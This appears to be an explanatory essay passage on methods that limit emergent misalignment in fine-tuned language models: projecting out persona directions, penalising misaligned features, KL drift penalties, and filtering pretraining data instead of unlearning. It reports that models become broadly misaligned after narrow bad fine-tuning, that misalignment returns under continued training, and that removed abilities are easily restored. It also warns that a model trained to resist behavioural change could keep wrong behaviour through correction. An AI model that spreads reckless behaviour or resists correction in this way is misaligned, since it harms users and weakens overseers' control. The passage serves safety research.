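Finding the directions is the difficult part. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave a Qwen model the same answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's activity came from how the model represented the speaker. Averaging this difference over many answers produced four directions for each of four subjects. The directions for code, for example, overlapped substantially with those for sports.

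Projecting these directions out during fine-tuning on bad advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to none. Projecting out the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Nobody would want that advice, but the result suggests that the projection removed the whole idea of a reckless speaker, not just its spread to other subjects. When Nadaf applied the projection after ordinary fine-tuning instead, it removed only about a third of the misalignment.

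Whether an intervention adds or subtracts a persona direction also matters. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which subtracting the direction during training, instead of projecting it out, raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that the model compensated for the subtraction. Preventative steering adds the direction instead, using the same effect in reverse.

### When the directions are incomplete

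If the direction a developer removes has a cosine of 0.9 with the one the model uses, the projection leaves $\sqrt{1-0.9^2}$, or about 44%, of the concept's scale. Since salience depends on the square of the scale, the model learns through that concept at 19% of the original rate. It would need about five times as much training to learn the same lesson, unless it first learned to fit the examples using another cue. An imprecise projection is therefore a soft bias, even though its equation looks like that of a hard one.

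A related method shows this happening over longer training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activity into many separate features. They looked for features whose activity differed between an ordinary Llama model and one made misaligned by training on bad financial advice. They kept the 20 features that made the ordinary model misaligned when activated and improved the misaligned model when reversed.

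Instead of projecting them out, they added a penalty to the training loss. For a feature that promotes misalignment, with activity $z_k$ in the model being trained and $z_k^0$ in the original, it is

$$\lambda\,\max(0,\;z_k-z_k^0)^2 .$$

The penalty applies only when the model strengthens the feature beyond its original level. A strong penalty reduced misalignment from 40% to 2.8%, but made 12% of answers incoherent. Across six kinds of bad training data, a more moderate penalty on average removed 93% of the misalignment and reduced performance on the training task by only about 4%. The features came from financial advice alone, so developers might be able to reuse one set across subjects.

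This was after one pass through the training examples, and with further passes misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Freezing all the later layers did not stop it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched the model again and found new features in the same layer that could produce misalignment. Penalizing these as well kept misalignment lower, which is good evidence that the original 20 were only some of the features the model could use, though nobody knows how many a complete set would include.

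### The drift penalty

A developer who does not know which concept to block can penalize every change. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a common version of this penalty,

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the answer probabilities of the model being trained, $\theta$, have moved from those of the original, $\theta_0$.

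The penalty depends on how much the answers change, not on whether the change is good. Let a trait start at 0 and the training examples call for 1, and approximate the loss as $\tfrac12(1-w)^2+\tfrac12\lambda w^2$. The trait ends at

$$w=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, a desired and an undesired trait both reach 0.5. A larger $\lambda$ reduces both further but leaves them equal, so the developer can't use it to weaken the undesired trait without also weakening the desired one.

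Kaczér and colleagues found that penalising a model for drifting from the original model was effective against broad misalignment, but also prevented models from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Models trained with the penalty did badly on a harmless arithmetic task that required answers very different from the original model's. Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding that misalignment returns after very little further training without the penalty.

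Computing the penalty on unrelated, neutral questions lets the model change its answers more on the training task, so the penalty mainly prevents lessons from spreading. That is useful if the developer wants a narrow lesson, but developers often want one trait to spread without another. For example, they may want the model to learn to answer in French but not to give dangerous advice. Riché and colleagues tested this version of the penalty in nine setups where both traits could generalize. It did worst overall of the methods they compared, even when they chose the best of three penalty strengths for each setup.

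Kaczér and colleagues got their best results by mixing ordinary helpful conversations into the training data. They picked the conversations with the largest relative gap between how well an aligned model and several misaligned models predicted the assistant's answer, with the misaligned models doing worse. At first this selected many refusals, which made the trained models incoherent, so they filtered refusals out. Unlike the drift penalty, these examples give the model information about which change to avoid.

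### Removing knowledge before anyone can misuse it

All these methods require the developer to control the training. Someone else may later fine-tune the model without masks or penalties, perhaps to restore what the developer removed. The developer would then want certain lessons to be as hard for the model to learn as a contraprepared pairing is for rats.

The most direct way to make a lesson hard to learn later is to leave the relevant text out of pretraining. According to Shilov and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that this withstands later fine-tuning better than trying to remove the knowledge from a finished model. Shilov's group measured the difference on their Wikipedia models by fine-tuning each one on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model whose biology knowledge was intact.

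| How the model lost its biology | Biology tokens needed to recover it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology articles. The models trained with strict filtering or masking needed about two-thirds of that amount to recover, so they seem to have been learning the subject almost from scratch. The unlearned model needed only about a seventh as many tokens as either of those models, which suggests that it had kept most of its knowledge.

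Results were similar in larger models. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, filtered and modular models with 800 million parameters resisted deliberate retraining on sensitive subjects, while a model that had gone through unlearning regained almost all of its ability in them. Filtered models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size as size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In absolute terms, though, larger filtered models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects missing from their training data.

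Methods applied to finished models have generally held up poorly. Cloud and colleagues cite many cases in which a few examples were enough to restore removed abilities, and Shilov and colleagues cite one in which harmless training on unrelated tasks did so. Tampering Attack Resistance, a 2024 method, fine-tunes a finished model to make removal last. Success on the developer's own tests is weak evidence for any such method, because a model can perform badly on those tests while the knowledge remains easy to recover. Nadaf similarly found that after an edit meant to delete a persona's directions from the weights, an equally small push brought the behaviour back, and about 97% of the directions reappeared where the edit had cleared them.

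### Adding text before fine-tuning

Developers can add text to early training as well as remove it, for example documents about the principles an AI should follow. If a model already strongly associates being an assistant with behaving well, it takes more bad examples to teach it otherwise later. Suppose bad examples push an association toward 1 under the error-correcting rule, with a learning rate of 0.1. A learner that starts at 0 reaches 0.5 after about 7 trials, and one that starts at −1 because of earlier good training needs about 13. The earlier training roughly doubles the number of bad examples required, but it does not change where the learner ends up.

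Testing different documents this way is expensive if each test means repeating the later stages of training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) proposes a shortcut called grafting. It trains the base model on the synthetic documents, records the change in the weights, $\Delta$, and adds the same change to the finished assistant:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}}=\theta_{\text{assistant}}+\Delta .$$

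The addition is always possible because both models have the same architecture. It may not have the same effect as real early training, though, because fine-tuning has changed the weights around it.

Another option is to label the training data. Africa and Holmes describe earlier work that tagged pretraining documents as good or bad, and a 2026 method that links unwanted material to a special quarantine token during an intermediate stage of training. As with inoculation prompts, related cues in the context can bring the unwanted behaviour back.

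### Slower is not impossible, and corrections get slower too

None of these methods makes a lesson impossible to learn. Filtering removes the examples, but the network can still represent what they would have taught. Deleting a module removes some weights, but the remaining ones can learn the same thing. Even retraining on 92 million tokens is an obstacle only to someone who lacks the text or the computing power. Retraining may not even be necessary, because a filtered model can still use information in its prompt.

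A delay can still be valuable if it makes misuse harder than the alternatives, but it slows corrections too. One classifier for hazardous biology, designed by O'Brien and colleagues, caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Using it would remove more than 8% of the training data, and a developer who later wanted the model to know that harmless material would have to teach it almost from scratch. Training a model to resist changes to its behaviour carries a greater risk, because the behaviour may turn out to be wrong and could then persist through the training meant to correct it, like a phobia that survives thousands of harmless encounters.

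Modules partly avoid this conflict. A developer who keeps a copy of a deleted module can restore its knowledge immediately, for everyone or only for trusted users, while an outsider with the reduced model has to retrain it to recover that knowledge. Restoring the module helps only if deleting it was the mistake. If the unwanted behaviour leaked into the weights the developer kept, deleting more modules will not remove it.
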